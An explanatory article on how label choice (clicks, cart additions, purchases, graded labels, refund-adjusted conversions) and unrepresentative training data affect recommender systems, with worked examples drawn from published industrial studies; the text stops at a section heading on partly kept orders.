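# How label choice and training data shape what recommender systems do for their users

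## How a recommender learns from records of what people did

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for one person from a collection too large to look through. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, video services to choose the next clip, social networks to order posts, and job sites to match vacancies with applicants. Elaine Rich built the first one, Grundy, in 1979. It used readers' descriptions of themselves to suggest books for the type of reader they seemed to be. Current systems mostly learn from what people did with earlier recommendations instead. Their builders therefore have to decide which recorded action counts as success, and to work with records in which some people, products and periods account for most of the data.

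### One recommendation, from retrieval to training data

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind LinkedIn's Feed, the stream of posts that members see on the site. When a member opens the Feed, several retrieval programs select candidate posts, some by the member's contacts and some by strangers. For each of the pooled candidates, typically 512, a ranking model estimates the probabilities that the member will like it, comment on it, share it or stay on it longer than a set time. The system combines these probabilities into one score using weights that LinkedIn chooses, sorts the posts by score, and then applies some business rules to the sorted list.

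The weights given to different actions can change the ranking even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose post A has a 30% chance of a long look and a 1% chance of a comment, and post B has a 20% chance of a long look and a 3% chance of a comment. If a comment weighs the same as a long look, A ranks first, with a score of 0.31 to B's 0.23. If a comment weighs ten times as much, B ranks first, with 0.50 to A's 0.40.

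Other companies arrange the steps differently. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) describes the "similar items" recommender at the Swiss online shop Digitec Galaxus, which retrieves products that attract similar visits, drops the unavailable ones, predicts each remaining product's chance of success and sorts them. According to *RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the Chinese video app Kuaishou used six steps in early 2024, which left 8,000, 3,000, 500, 120, 10 and finally 6 videos. Simple models narrow the selection first because an elaborate model could not get through thousands of videos in the time available. By September 2026 some of the steps were merging. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes a single model that handles retrieval, preliminary ranking and final ranking, though it still learns from the same kind of records.

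These records are stored in a log of what the system showed to whom and what they did next. Recording exposure, the showing of an item to a person, takes some care. The Digitec Galaxus recommender offers up to 16 products, but only four and a half fit on a standard desktop screen at first, so the shop records an exposure only when a product comes into view. Kuaishou keeps a separate field for whether the person saw a video, because people leave the app before reaching the sixth video. Most items that a recommender considers but doesn't choose never get a response. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that the ranking model at the shopping site Taobao scores hundreds of items per request, many of which nobody sees.

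LinkedIn turns the items it shows users into training examples and updates its model every day, so the lists it shows today affect the lists it shows tomorrow. This is usually called a feedback loop, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) draws it as a circle from user to data to model and back to user.

### Training examples, labels and cross-entropy

A training example describes one exposure. The Kuaishou log that Li and colleagues released to the public has these fields, among others:

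| Part of the example | What the log holds |
|---|---|
| Person | user number, age, gender, province |
| Item | video number, author, category, length, upload time |
| Context | request number, time of the request, device |
| Response | playing time, effective view, long view, like, follow, forward, comment |

According to *OneMall* (2026), Kuaishou's shopping service adds facts about the person and the item together, such as the person's recent clicks and purchases among items of the same kind.

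Each training example has a label, which is the value the model learns to predict. The label is usually 1 if the recommendation succeeded, which is called a positive label, and 0 if it didn't. Somebody has to choose which user response counts as success. In the Kuaishou log of about 38 million exposures, 23% get a positive label if success means a long view, 4% if it means a like, and fewer than 1% if it means a comment. A model trained on comments will learn something quite different from one trained on long views, even though the people and videos are the same.

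Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. LinkedIn uses binary cross-entropy, a common choice for labels of this kind. With *y* for the label and *p* for the predicted probability of a positive label, the loss on one example is

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the model predicted a click with probability 0.2 and the person clicked, the loss is 1.61. A prediction of 0.6 would have given a loss of 0.51. If the person did not click, the loss for the prediction of 0.2 is 0.22. Training changes the model's internal numbers in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. In the usual design, the model computes a raw score and converts it to a probability. Training moves that score in proportion to *y* − *p*, where *y* is 1 for a click and 0 for a non-click, and *p* is the predicted probability. After a prediction of 0.2, a click raises the score by 0.8 units and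 a non-click lowers it by 0.2.

If 100 exposures have the same input features and 20 of them led to a click, the model's prediction for them settles at 0.2. At that value, each of the 20 clicks pushes the prediction up by 0.8 and each of the 80 non-clicks pushes it down by 0.2, so both sides total 16 and cancel. A trained model therefore returns the frequency with which the chosen label was positive among similar cases in the training data.

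Even routine sampling of the training data can change the click frequency. To save computing, LinkedIn keeps every exposure that led to a click but only a random tenth of the rest. If 50 of 1,000 exposures lead to a click, the training data contain 50 clicks and about 95 non-clicks, so the click frequency is about 34% rather than 5%. This doesn't affect a ranking by clicks alone, because it multiplies every post's odds of a click by ten and so keeps their order. But it does distort a test, so Hertel and colleagues evaluate their model on the full data.

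### Where the learned frequency and the wanted outcome come apart

One gap is between the label and the outcome that matters to the person. Sun (2025), in *Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?*, starts from a standard definition of the task, which is to find the item most useful to the user. Companies don't record usefulness, so they infer it from proxies, such as whether the person clicked, listened or bought. Sun points out that a purchase has several stages, in which the buyer puts the item in a cart, pays, waits for delivery, uses it and perhaps returns it. A label taken at one stage leaves out whatever happens later, and which stage a shop should use is a separate question. In job recommendation, the interaction that matters may happen where the site cannot observe it.

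Google asked users of one of its large recommenders to rate items they had recently consumed. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) explains that the company did this because what people do on a platform does not always match what they say they want.

The other gap is between the recorded cases and the target population, meaning the people and situations that the deployed system will serve. Data are representative when the people, items and situations of the target population appear in the right proportions, or when the builders can reweight them so that they do. LinkedIn's daily data come mostly from its most active members. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a system, LinkedIn's new ranking model raised time spent by 2.38% among members who visit daily and by 0.82% among those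 who visit monthly, but had no measurable effect among new members. The skew in the data may not be the cause, because the model works from a member's history and new members have hardly any. Hertel and colleagues also saw no sign that daily updating made the model worse for infrequent visitors.

Whatever the cause, a difference of this kind is relevant to user-side fairness, which means that recommendations are comparably good for different groups of users. Supplier-side fairness means that comparably relevant items from different suppliers get comparable exposure, so that a small seller's lamp does not appear on the ninth page merely because few people have had the chance to click on it.

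Training data can have the right label and still cover the wrong cases, or the reverse. If a video service could record true satisfaction, but only for its heaviest users, its data would leave out everyone else. If it recorded every click by every user, the data would cover everyone but would not show who was glad to have clicked.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Large companies have an enormous amount of data, and it is tempting to think that volume will sort this out. For cases that look alike to the model, though, more records only bring the prediction closer to the average label among recorded cases. The builders want the average outcome in the target population. The difference between the two is

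(average label among recorded cases − average label in the target population) + (average label in the target population − average outcome in the target population)

and the number of records appears in neither bracket. Chen and colleagues put the point about skewed data in general form: the model that fits such data best differs from the model that would serve the target population best, and some gap remains even with a sufficiently large training set.

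A longer log can help a model predict light users' clicks, if the model can tell them apart from heavy users. If light users supply a tenth of the log, a log ten times as long holds ten times as many of them. But the model will still predict only clicks, and only for the light users who got into the log. More data also eventually stops helping. At Digitec Galaxus, Weiss and colleagues found in earlier A/B tests that more click data no longer improved the click-prediction model.

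Uneven coverage can bias even a large survey. Suppose a company has 100 heavy users, 80 of whom like a feature, and 100 light users, 40 of whom like it. True approval is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Half of the heavy users and a tenth of the light users answer a survey, and within each group, those who like the feature are as likely to answer as those who do not. The company receives 50 answers from heavy users, 40 of them favourable, and 10 from light users, 4 of them favourable, so measured approval is 44 out of 60, or 73%. Surveying 20,000 users with the same habits would still give the wrong figure of 73%, but with a much smaller margin of error.

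Something similar happened on a national scale in 2021. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, but by May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of home addresses, was off by about 4 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey was at one stage no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people. For a share near 60%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 15 points, close to the Facebook survey's error in May.

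### Inverse propensity weighting

The company with the 200 users can do better without collecting new answers if it knows how likely each group was to respond. The probability that an outcome was recorded is called its propensity, which here is 0.5 for heavy users and 0.1 for light users. Inverse propensity weighting gives each record a weight of one divided by its propensity, so an answer from a heavy user counts twice and an answer from a light user counts ten times.

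| | Answers | Favourable | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50 | 40 | 2 | 100 | 80 |
| Light users | 10 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 44 | | 200 | 120 |

The weighted approval rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%, which matches the true rate. Training multiplies the loss on each example by that example's weight, so a mistake on a rarely recorded case also counts for the similar cases that went unrecorded.

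Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this weighting method, which survey statisticians had long used, to the training and testing of recommenders. They took a complete set of film ratings and hid about 95% of them, leaving the skew found in real data, where people seldom rate films they dislike. Then they compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly predicted five stars for some of the one-star ratings, and the second wrongly predicted five stars for an equal number of four-star ratings. The first set was worse, with a true average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026 for the second. An ordinary average over the visible ratings reversed the order, giving 0.011 and 0.173, because nearly all the one-star ratings that the first set got wrong were hidden. The weighted average gave 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

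The method works only if every propensity is above zero, since no weight can recover the views of a group that never answers. Small propensities also make the estimates unstable. If five of the ten light users in the example had approved instead of four, that one person would have moved the weighted figure from 60% to 65%. The problem was severe for Google's recommender, where users answered only about 2% of surveys. Christakopoulou and colleagues capped the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but lets a little of the bias back in. In their live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most among users who rarely answer surveys and rose slightly among those who answer most often.

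Outside an experiment, researchers also have to estimate the propensities. At TikTok, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, trained one model to predict who would answer a survey and used its predictions to weight the training of a second model, which predicts the answer. With this weighting, the probability that the second model ranked an "I don't like it" above some other reply rose from 0.71 to 0.855 in the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of an answer. This is a large gain, though the check could only include people who answered.

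The hardest condition to meet is that, among people with the same recorded traits, whether someone responds must be unrelated to what they would say. Suppose the ten light users who reply are mostly fans, so seven of them approve instead of four. The weights stay the same, but the estimate rises to 75%. Google's data gave reason to worry about this, since higher satisfaction scores went with higher response rates. The vaccination surveys did too. The US Census Bureau weighted its large survey by age, sex, state, education and race, but its vaccination estimate in May 2021 was still 14 percentage points too high.

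## Which action counts as success in a shop: clicks, cart additions or purchases

Weighting the records changes how much each one counts in training, but not its label. A shop's log usually records several actions that could serve as the label. Suppose a shopper sees a lamp, clicks on it, puts it in the cart and leaves without paying. The exposure is labeled 1 if the model predicts clicks or cart additions, and 0 if it predicts purchases. Training on this record therefore raises the lamp's score in a click or cart model and lowers it in a purchase model.

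Shoppers normally click on a recommended product before they buy it, so

purchases per exposure = clicks per exposure × purchases per click

A model trained on clicks learns how likely a user is to click on a product, but not how likely that click is to lead to a purchase. The share of clicks that become purchases varies between products, so ranking by clicks can produce a different order from ranking by purchases. For example, a striking photograph can draw many clicks from people who don't intend to buy.

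### Three labels in one shop

At Digitec Galaxus, Weiss and colleagues trained one version of the model that ranks "similar items" to predict clicks, another to predict cart additions and a third to predict orders. All three were collections of decision trees, trained on log data from the same twelve weeks in early 2025 with the same input features and tuning procedure. Because clicks are far more common than orders, Weiss and colleagues used equal samples of three million product displays for each version. They kept only the occasions on which the shopper took the action being predicted on at least one product in the recommendation block, which brought the share of positive labels to between 14% and 16% in all three samples.

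The live test ran for twelve days from 30 April 2025, with about 1.8 million displays of the block in each of four groups. Three of the groups each saw the products sorted by one of the models. The fourth saw them sorted by how often they turn up in similar visits, the measure the shop uses to retrieve them.

The cart and order models both raised cart additions, orders and sales value by statistically significant amounts. The order model raised sales value the most, by more than five times as much as the click model, but it slightly reduced clicks. The click model had no statistically significant gains on these three measures, and it did not raise clicks either.

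Weiss and colleagues put the click model's failure down to the strength of the baseline. Sorting by similar visits already reflects what shoppers tend to click on next, and the click model relied on that same similarity more than on anything else. Its accuracy also levelled off with less data than the other two models needed. These were the five most important features in each model:

| | Click model | Cart model | Order model |
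|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | similar visits | similar visits | similar visits |
| 2 | upper estimate of the rating | similar appearance | shopper has seen the item before |
| 3 | average rating | shopper has seen the item before | sales rank, last 28 days |
| 4 | traffic to the item | relative sales rank, last 28 days | similar appearance |
| 5 | similar appearance | total sales | share of sales in its product type, last 28 days |

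The order model relies on items the shopper has already seen, but Weiss and colleagues found that it did not crowd out new products. The share of clicks that led to a product new to the shopper was similar in all the groups. However, they counted orders that followed a click in the block, and some of those shoppers might have been reminded of a product they would have bought anyway by another route. If so, the shop as a whole gained less than the block did.

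Earlier tests in several countries and most product segments gave consistent results, but Weiss and colleagues do not claim their figures hold elsewhere. They tested one company, whose shops share a similar layout, for less than two weeks, and they warn that small shops may have too few orders to copy the method.

### When more clicks mean fewer sales

At Mercari, a Japanese marketplace where people sell to each other, models trained to predict clicks raised clicks, but purchases fell. *Problem Formulation over Feature Engineering* (Watanabe, Shido et al., 2026) describes three attempts to rank items on Mercari's home screen. The first model predicted taps, which are clicks on a phone. In a two-week A/B test with about 2.1 million users per group, the share of sessions with a tap rose by 5.1%, while the purchases per user that Mercari credits to these recommendations fell by 12.6%. The team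 suspected that the model had too little information about the items, so they added features computed from photos and descriptions. The second model predicted taps better on stored data, but in its live test taps rose by 9.2% and purchases fell by 18.6%.

Both models tended to recommend items that people like to look at but seldom buy. The first model's lists contained 35% more items priced at 10,000 yen or above than the control group's, and 48% more in bad condition. Shoppers liked items about as often as before, but fewer of those who liked an item started a purchase, 2.99% with the first model's choices compared with 3.69% in the control group.

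OTTO, a large German online shop, got the opposite result. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders, then tested five balances on separate groups of users for two weeks in 2024. As the balance moved towards clicks, the click rate rose by 0.9% for every 0.2% fall in purchases per click. Multiplying the two factors gives a net gain of about 0.7% in purchases per exposure, and OTTO did sell more units. At Mercari, the same calculation gives a net loss, because taps rose by about 5% in the first test but purchases per tap must have fallen by roughly a sixth.

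The effect of a click label also depends on the rest of the system. *Equip Pre-ranking with Target Attention by Residual Quantization* (2025) reports an eight-day test at Taobao in June 2025, in which a new preliminary ranking model trained only on clicks raised the click rate by 0.57% and the conversion rate by 4.59%. The paper attributes the conversion gain to the way Taobao already picks items for display, which is by their expected sales value. A model that learns to tell displayed items from the rest would therefore also learn signs of sales value. The higher conversion rate fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

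### Graded labels

A shop can count several actions at once by using a graded label, which gives some credit for each action and more for those closer to a purchase. Graded labels don't always help. In *Using Graded Implicit Feedback for Bayesian Personalized Ranking*, Lerche and Jannach (2014) trained a model on pairs of products that the same shopper had viewed at Zalando, a fashion shop. When they treated the more recently viewed product as the preferred one, the share of later purchases among the top ten recommendations rose from 5.4% to 7.1%. It fell to 4.3% when they instead used the product viewed more often.

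The American retailer Target derives its grades from its own sales statistics. Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels*, describe the label, which trains a model that ranks search results. For each search query, product and week, they sort the sessions by the furthest step the shopper took. If *P* sessions ended in a purchase, *A* in a cart addition and *C* in a click, the label is

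*L* = *P* + (total purchases ÷ total cart additions) × *A* + (total purchases ÷ total clicks) × *C*

The totals cover all the training data, and a view without a click earns nothing. If the site has one purchase for every 4 cart additions and every 20 clicks, the weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.05. Two items might then compare like this:

| | Purchases | Cart additions | Clicks | Graded label | Purchase-only label |
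|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 2 | 4 | 100 | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 | 2 |
| Item B | 4 | 8 | 20 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4 |

A ranks first under the graded label and B ranks first under the purchase-only label. Target then divides each graded label by the highest one for the same query and multiplies by four, which gives A a 4 and B a 3.5. This keeps queries with a lot of activity from outweighing those with little.

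Item A leads entirely because of clicks. Each click counts as the average number of purchases per click, so A gets five purchases' worth of credit for 100 sessions in which nobody bought it. An item with 160 clicks and no purchases would get the same score as A. Across the whole site, the formula gives the three kinds of action equal total credit, with 1,000 points each for the 1,000 purchases, 4,000 cart additions and 20,000 clicks.

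However, B's lead under the purchase-only label rests on only six purchases. If each purchase were equally likely to go to either item, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur about 69% of the time. A split of 100 clicks to 20 would hardly ever occur by chance. So although purchases matter, the purchase-only label may be favoring B because of chance. The graded label relies on the difference in clicks, which is surely real but may not matter.

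Target's two-week live test is decent evidence for its new ranking model but weak evidence for its new graded-label formula. With an older, hand-set graded label, the new model raised the purchase rate by 2.38% over the previous system. With the new formula, it raised the rate by 2.85%. Gaydhani and colleagues compared each version only with the previous system, so the gap of about half a point between the two labels may be chance. The gap also came from common queries, where the gains were 4.39% with the old label and 5.27% with the new one. For medium-frequency queries, the new label did slightly worse than the old one, and for rare queries the two were practically equal. With the new label, clicks fell by more than 2% in both of these groups.

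Mercari's third model gives a stronger result for graded labels. Its label is 4 if the user buys the item within seven days, 3 for a like or a tap on related items on its page, 2 for opening the full description, and 1 for a tap followed by at least three seconds of viewing. The team also switched to a loss that compares pairs of items from the same session and penalises a wrong order, most heavily where swapping the two would improve the list most. Taps rose by 17.6% and credited purchases by 19.2% compared with showing the retrieved items without further ranking. These gains can't be attributed to the label alone, because the loss, the sampling of examples and the retrieval model had all changed since the second attempt.

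### Plentiful weak signals and scarce strong ones

Watanabe and colleagues say they started with taps because purchases were rare. In their later training data, which cover only sessions with at least one tap, 30.8% of exposures led to a tap and 1.28% to a purchase, or about 24 taps per purchase.

Rare events give noisy estimates because a count of *n* independent events has a random error of about √*n*. Suppose shoppers click on a product in 5% of exposures and buy it in 0.25%. After 10,000 exposures, the shop has about 500 clicks, with an error of roughly 4%, and 25 purchases, with an error of 20%. After 400 exposures, it has 20 clicks, with an error of 22%, and one purchase, which is too few to conclude much from. A longer log reduces this random error, but not the error from using clicks to stand in for purchases. Clicks are therefore the better guide to sales when data are limited, provided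 they correlate with purchases, and purchases become the better guide as the log grows.

Mercari's data show how this works out at a large company. Watanabe and colleagues trained three models on the same 44.3 million examples, changing only the label and the loss. They scored each model by how close to the top of its lists the right items came, where 1 is a perfect order:

| Model trained on | Score for taps | Score for purchases |
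|---|---|---|
| Taps | 0.749 | 0.719 |
| Purchases | 0.700 | 0.775 |
| Graded label | 0.755 | 0.743 |

The purchase model predicted purchases best even though its positive labels were rare, presumably because 1.28% of 44.3 million is still more than half a million purchases. Mercari still deployed the graded model because it also wants the home screen to encourage browsing. Its case for a graded label therefore depends more on wanting both browsing and purchases than on having too few purchases.

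A small shop may have only a few hundred orders in total, and even a large one has few for rarely bought products. A model can partly make up for this by learning from features such as price and rating, since what it learns from products that sell often can apply to similar ones that don't. *On Application of Learning to Rank for E-Commerce Search* (2019, first presented in 2017) recommends using click rates for groups of queries with too few orders and switching to order rates once there are enough. In its tests, models trained on order rates also most reliably predicted other outcomes, such as clicks and revenue. The Digitec Galaxus result fits this advice for shops with plenty of orders.

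Some shops have no purchase records to train on, for instance because of privacy rules. *PARS* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on browsing alone, assuming that most browsing sequences include something the person wants to acquire. Ye and colleagues report that the model beat some methods that use purchases. Their assumption is hard to check. In three public datasets, 75%, 21% and 6% of sequences included a recorded purchase. They argue that people in the sequences without one may have bought later or elsewhere, but their evidence comes from the model's own predictions.

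Clicks may also contribute to sales that a purchase label misses. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Alibaba's shopping search that combines 17 predictions, including the chance of a click and of a purchase above a given price. The system uses logged data to learn weights that raise what a shopper spends over four days. The predicted click received the largest weight, averaging 0.40 out of a total of 1, compared with 0.33 when the goal was one day's spending. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clicks lead people to explore more products, which increases spending over a longer period. In a 41-day live test, the system raised sales value by 0.36% compared with a ranking term based on the expected sales value of each display. The weights are weaker evidence than the live test, because eager shoppers may both click more and spend more without one causing the other.

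### One set of weights for different people

Target's weights are averages over the whole site, so they can fit parts of it badly. Suppose groceries sell once in 5 clicks and furniture once in 200, and the label gives a click 0.05 points and a purchase 1. For each purchase, the clicks add 10 points for furniture and 0.25 for groceries. Without the shop intending it, furniture in effect gets a click label, while groceries get something close to a purchase label.

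Users differ, as products do, and *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for systems that combine several predictions into one score. In its hypothetical example, a job site has one group of users who prefer jobs that sound attractive and tend to click on them, and another who prefer jobs that suit their background and tend to apply for them. The site predicts clicks and applications, then adds the two predictions using the same weights for every user.

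Suppose 80% of users value a click at 0.8 and an application at 0.2, and the other 20% value them the other way round:

| | Chance of a click | Chance of an application | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The average user's weights are 0.68 for a click and 0.32 for an application. With these weights, job A scores 0.372 and job B scores 0.352, so everyone sees A first. This maximises the average value, but it gives the minority 0.18 when they could have had 0.28. Both predictions are exact for both groups, so auditing either model alone would reveal no errors. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which sets an upper limit on the gap between groups. One part of that limit shrinks as the predictions improve, and the other depends on how far the common weights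 are from what each group wants.

One remedy is to give each group its own weights, but treating people differently because of their sex or ethnicity raises legal problems. Some shops set weights by behaviour instead. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model at Taobao that raises the weight on predicted purchases for shoppers who seem ready to buy, and the weight on predicted clicks for those who are browsing. In two-week tests in five parts of the app, the largest gain in purchases per visit was 5.22%. The system also changes which products it retrieves and which models it runs, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed. The system can't help in the case that worries Hsu and colleagues, where two people have identical records but want different things.

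Hsu and colleagues keep one set of weights for everyone but choose it differently. They use Bayesian optimisation, a method that tries some weights, records the results, estimates how the results depend on the weights and picks the next ones to try. Usually the aim is the highest average benefit. They add a second aim, an equality score that for two groups is

1 − 2 × [(*s*₁ − ½)² + (*s*₂ − ½)²]

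where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are each group's average benefit divided by the sum of the two averages. The score is 1 when the groups benefit equally. In the job example, showing A to everyone gives 0.84. Equal weights on clicks and applications would put B first and raise the score to 0.98, while the average benefit would fall from 0.372 to 0.352.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method in simulations with one artificial dataset and three built from records of films, clothing and electronics. They split users into groups of 80% and 20%, gave the groups different preferences, and started from models that were about equally accurate for both. On all four datasets, their method produced significantly more equal results than either trying weights at random or optimising only the average benefit. Overall, it also found the best combinations of equality and average benefit, although for electronics the average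 benefit was slightly lower than with random weights.

Hsu and colleagues could measure each group's benefit exactly because they simulated the users and set their preferences. A real job site would have to find out what each group wants, perhaps by asking. It would also have to check the steps before ranking, because if the retrieval program selects jobs by expected clicks alone, many jobs that suit the minority never reach the ranking model, and no choice of weights can bring them back.

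## Purchases that are returned or only partly kept

A purchase label counts a sale as a success even if the customer later returns the item. Returns are common in online fashion. The fashion shop Zalando reports that its customers send back half of the items they order. *Leveraging the Power of Images in Managing Product Return Rates* gives return rates of 13% to 96% for individual items at another European clothing retailer, with an average of 53%.

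Suppose that 10% of the shoppers who click on item A buy it, and 40% of those buyers return it. Of those who click on item B, 8% buy it and 10% of the buyers return it. For every 1,000 clicks:

| | Purchases | Returned | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Item B | 80 | 8 | 72 |

A model trained on purchases ranks product A above product B because 10% of the people who click on A buy it, compared with 8% for B. But 7.2% of the people who click on B keep it, compared with 6% for A, and A produces five times as many return parcels per click.

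How often the two rankings disagree depends on the shop. When return rates range from 13% to 96%, buyers keep between 87% and 4% of an item's sales, so one item could sell twenty times as well as another and still leave fewer people with something they wanted. The conflict seems milder on Alibaba's Taobao, where Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* that items with higher purchase rates generally had lower refund rates, although refunds rose again among the items with the highest purchase rates.

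### One label or two

A net conversion is a purchase that follows a click and does not later end in a refund. Its probability is

p(net conversion) = p(purchase) × (1 − p(refund given purchase))

which for item A is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. The simplest way to predict it is to give each click a single label, 1 if the shopper bought the item and kept it, and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data a model trained on this label would settle at the right frequency.

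If a single label marks kept purchases as one and everything else as zero, someone who buys an item and gets a refund lowers its score as much as someone who clicks on it and leaves. This is a problem because real data are limited and refunds make up a small share of the zeros. *Entire Space Cascade Delayed Feedback Modeling for Effective Conversion Rate Prediction* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2023) used data from an Alibaba recommender in which 560 million clicks led to 3.75 million purchases and 0.61 million refunds. Under a single label, only about one zero in 900 would come from a refund. The model would have to learn what disappoints buyers from those few cases, with nothing in the label to distinguish them from the other zeros.

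The single label also hides differences that a shop could act on. Suppose 14.4% of the people who click on item C buy it, and half of those buyers return it. Its net conversion rate is 7.2%, the same as B's. If buyers return C mainly because it runs small, size advice might raise its rate well above B's, but the label doesn't distinguish the two items.

### Waiting for a purchase, then for a refund

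Purchases and refunds don't happen at once, so the system needs an attribution window, a limit on how long it waits before recording that the event did not happen. Zhao and colleagues used three days for the purchase and three for the refund, counting the day on which each wait begins. If a shopper clicks on Monday, the purchase label is final at the end of Wednesday. A shopper who buys on Wednesday can still ask for a refund until the end of Friday, so the net conversion label is final only then. A model trained only on complete labels therefore has no data from the last few days, when new products may have arrived or prices may have changed.

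Training earlier lowers the estimate by treating clicks as failures when they will later lead to a purchase. It also raises the estimate by treating purchases as successes when they will later end in a refund.

The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, ECAD, gets some use out of recent clicks by adding predictions over shorter periods. For example,

p(purchase within a day) = p(purchase) × p(within a day given purchase)

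Yesterday's clicks already have a label showing whether the user bought within a day. The probability of buying within a day is the probability of an eventual purchase times the probability that such a purchase happens within a day, so training on the one-day label also improves the estimate of eventual purchase. ECAD applies the same method to refunds.

The length of the window also determines which refunds count. Most refunds in the Taobao data come quickly, and Luo and colleagues got their best results when their system waited no more than about 15 minutes for one, by which time hardly anyone can have tried on a garment. *SizeFlags* (Nestler, Karessli and colleagues, 2021) reports that returns take days or even weeks to reach Zalando. A net conversion label with a three-day refund window therefore probably captures many cancelled orders but misses many returns of clothes that didn't fit.

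### Refund predictions for people who have not bought

Only buyers can ask for a refund, but a recommender needs a refund estimate for everybody who might click. Zhao and colleagues' data had about 150 clicks for every purchase, and buyers are not representative of clickers. For instance, they may know the brand and its sizes better. A refund model trained only on buyers has few examples to learn from and may do badly on people unlike those buyers.

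ECAD therefore trains on the probability of a purchase followed by a refund, which is p(purchase) × p(refund given purchase), or 0.04 for item A. Every click has a label for this combined event, so every click can contribute to training. The purchase and refund predictions also share the layers that turn facts about the shopper and the item into numbers, which are trained on all the clicks. However, we cannot tell from a click without a purchase whether that person would have kept the item.

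Zhao and colleagues trained several versions on ten days of data and tested them on the eleventh. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Version | AUC for refunds | AUC for net conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Single net conversion label | – | 0.8582 |
| Separate purchase and refund models | 0.6705 | 0.8593 |
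| Joint training on all clicks, complete labels only | 0.6747 | 0.8591 |
| ECAD | 0.6800 | 0.8621 |
| Joint training with every label known in advance | 0.6846 | 0.8633 |

Splitting the label alone helped a little. Joint training improved refund predictions, but it helped net conversion only once ECAD restored the recent clicks. Refunds remained much harder to predict than purchases, for which the AUC was about 0.86.

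In a seven-day live test, ECAD raised the net conversion rate by 5.21% compared with the single net conversion label. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the test doesn't show how much a shop would gain by replacing a plain purchase label, because no group used one.

### Fresh labels, corrected later

Purchase rates on Taobao change from hour to hour, so Luo and colleagues built a successor, TESLA, that trains continuously. They tested it on CASCADE, a public dataset they made from 25 days of Taobao's display advertising. It contains 41.0 million clicks, 3.7 million purchases and 2.0 million refunds, with the time of each. More than half of the purchases ended in a refund, but this share isn't typical, because Luo and colleagues oversampled active users with high refund rates.

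TESLA waits about 15 minutes after a click. If the shopper hasn't bought by then, the click enters the training data as a 0, and a later purchase enters as an additional 1. Suppose 1,000 clicks lead to 100 purchases, half of them after the wait. The model first sees 50 ones and 950 zeros, and later another 50 ones. That makes 100 ones among 1,050 examples, or 9.5% instead of the true 10%. To correct this, TESLA weights the examples as follows, where *p* is the probability of a purchase and *d* the probability that a purchase comes after the wait:

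weight of a 1 = 1 + *pd*

weight of a 0 = (1 − *p*)(1 + *pd*) ÷ (1 − *p* + *pd*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, each 1 counts as 1.05 and each 0 as about 0.995. The weighted 1s add up to 105 and the weighted 0s to 945, so the 1s again make up 10% of the total. TESLA handles refunds the same way, with a second waiting period that starts at the purchase. It estimates the delays from older logs, so its weights will be wrong if people suddenly decide faster, as they might during a sale.

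Before building TESLA, Luo and colleagues compared direct and two-step prediction, using a simpler correction for delays:

| | AUC for net conversions | Predicted rate ÷ actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of net conversion | 0.7514 | 1.24 |
| Purchase and refund predicted separately | 0.7525 | 1.04 |

The two methods ranked items in nearly the same order, but direct prediction overestimated net conversion by 24%. An error that affects all items alike doesn't change their ranking, but it matters if, for example, the price of an advertisement depends on the predicted rate. Luo and colleagues argue that the direct model overestimates because it cannot distinguish refunds from non-purchases and relies too much on signs that someone intends to buy. Timing may also have contributed, because a purchase enters the data as a success and a later refund doesn't erase it.

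On the CASCADE data, updating a model continuously with incomplete labels worked better than updating it daily with complete ones. The daily model reached an AUC of 0.7476, while the simplest continuous method reached 0.7525. The best earlier method reached 0.7552 and TESLA 0.7588, compared with 0.7643 for a model given every label in advance.

Most of TESLA's lead comes from sharing part of the model between the purchase and refund predictions. With two separate models and the same weights, its AUC was only 0.7555. A small part of the lead comes from an extra training step that counts fast purchases more than slow ones, because fast buyers tend to have higher purchase rates. Slow buyers therefore have less influence on the model. Luo and colleagues report no separate results for them and no live test.

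### Orders that are kept in part

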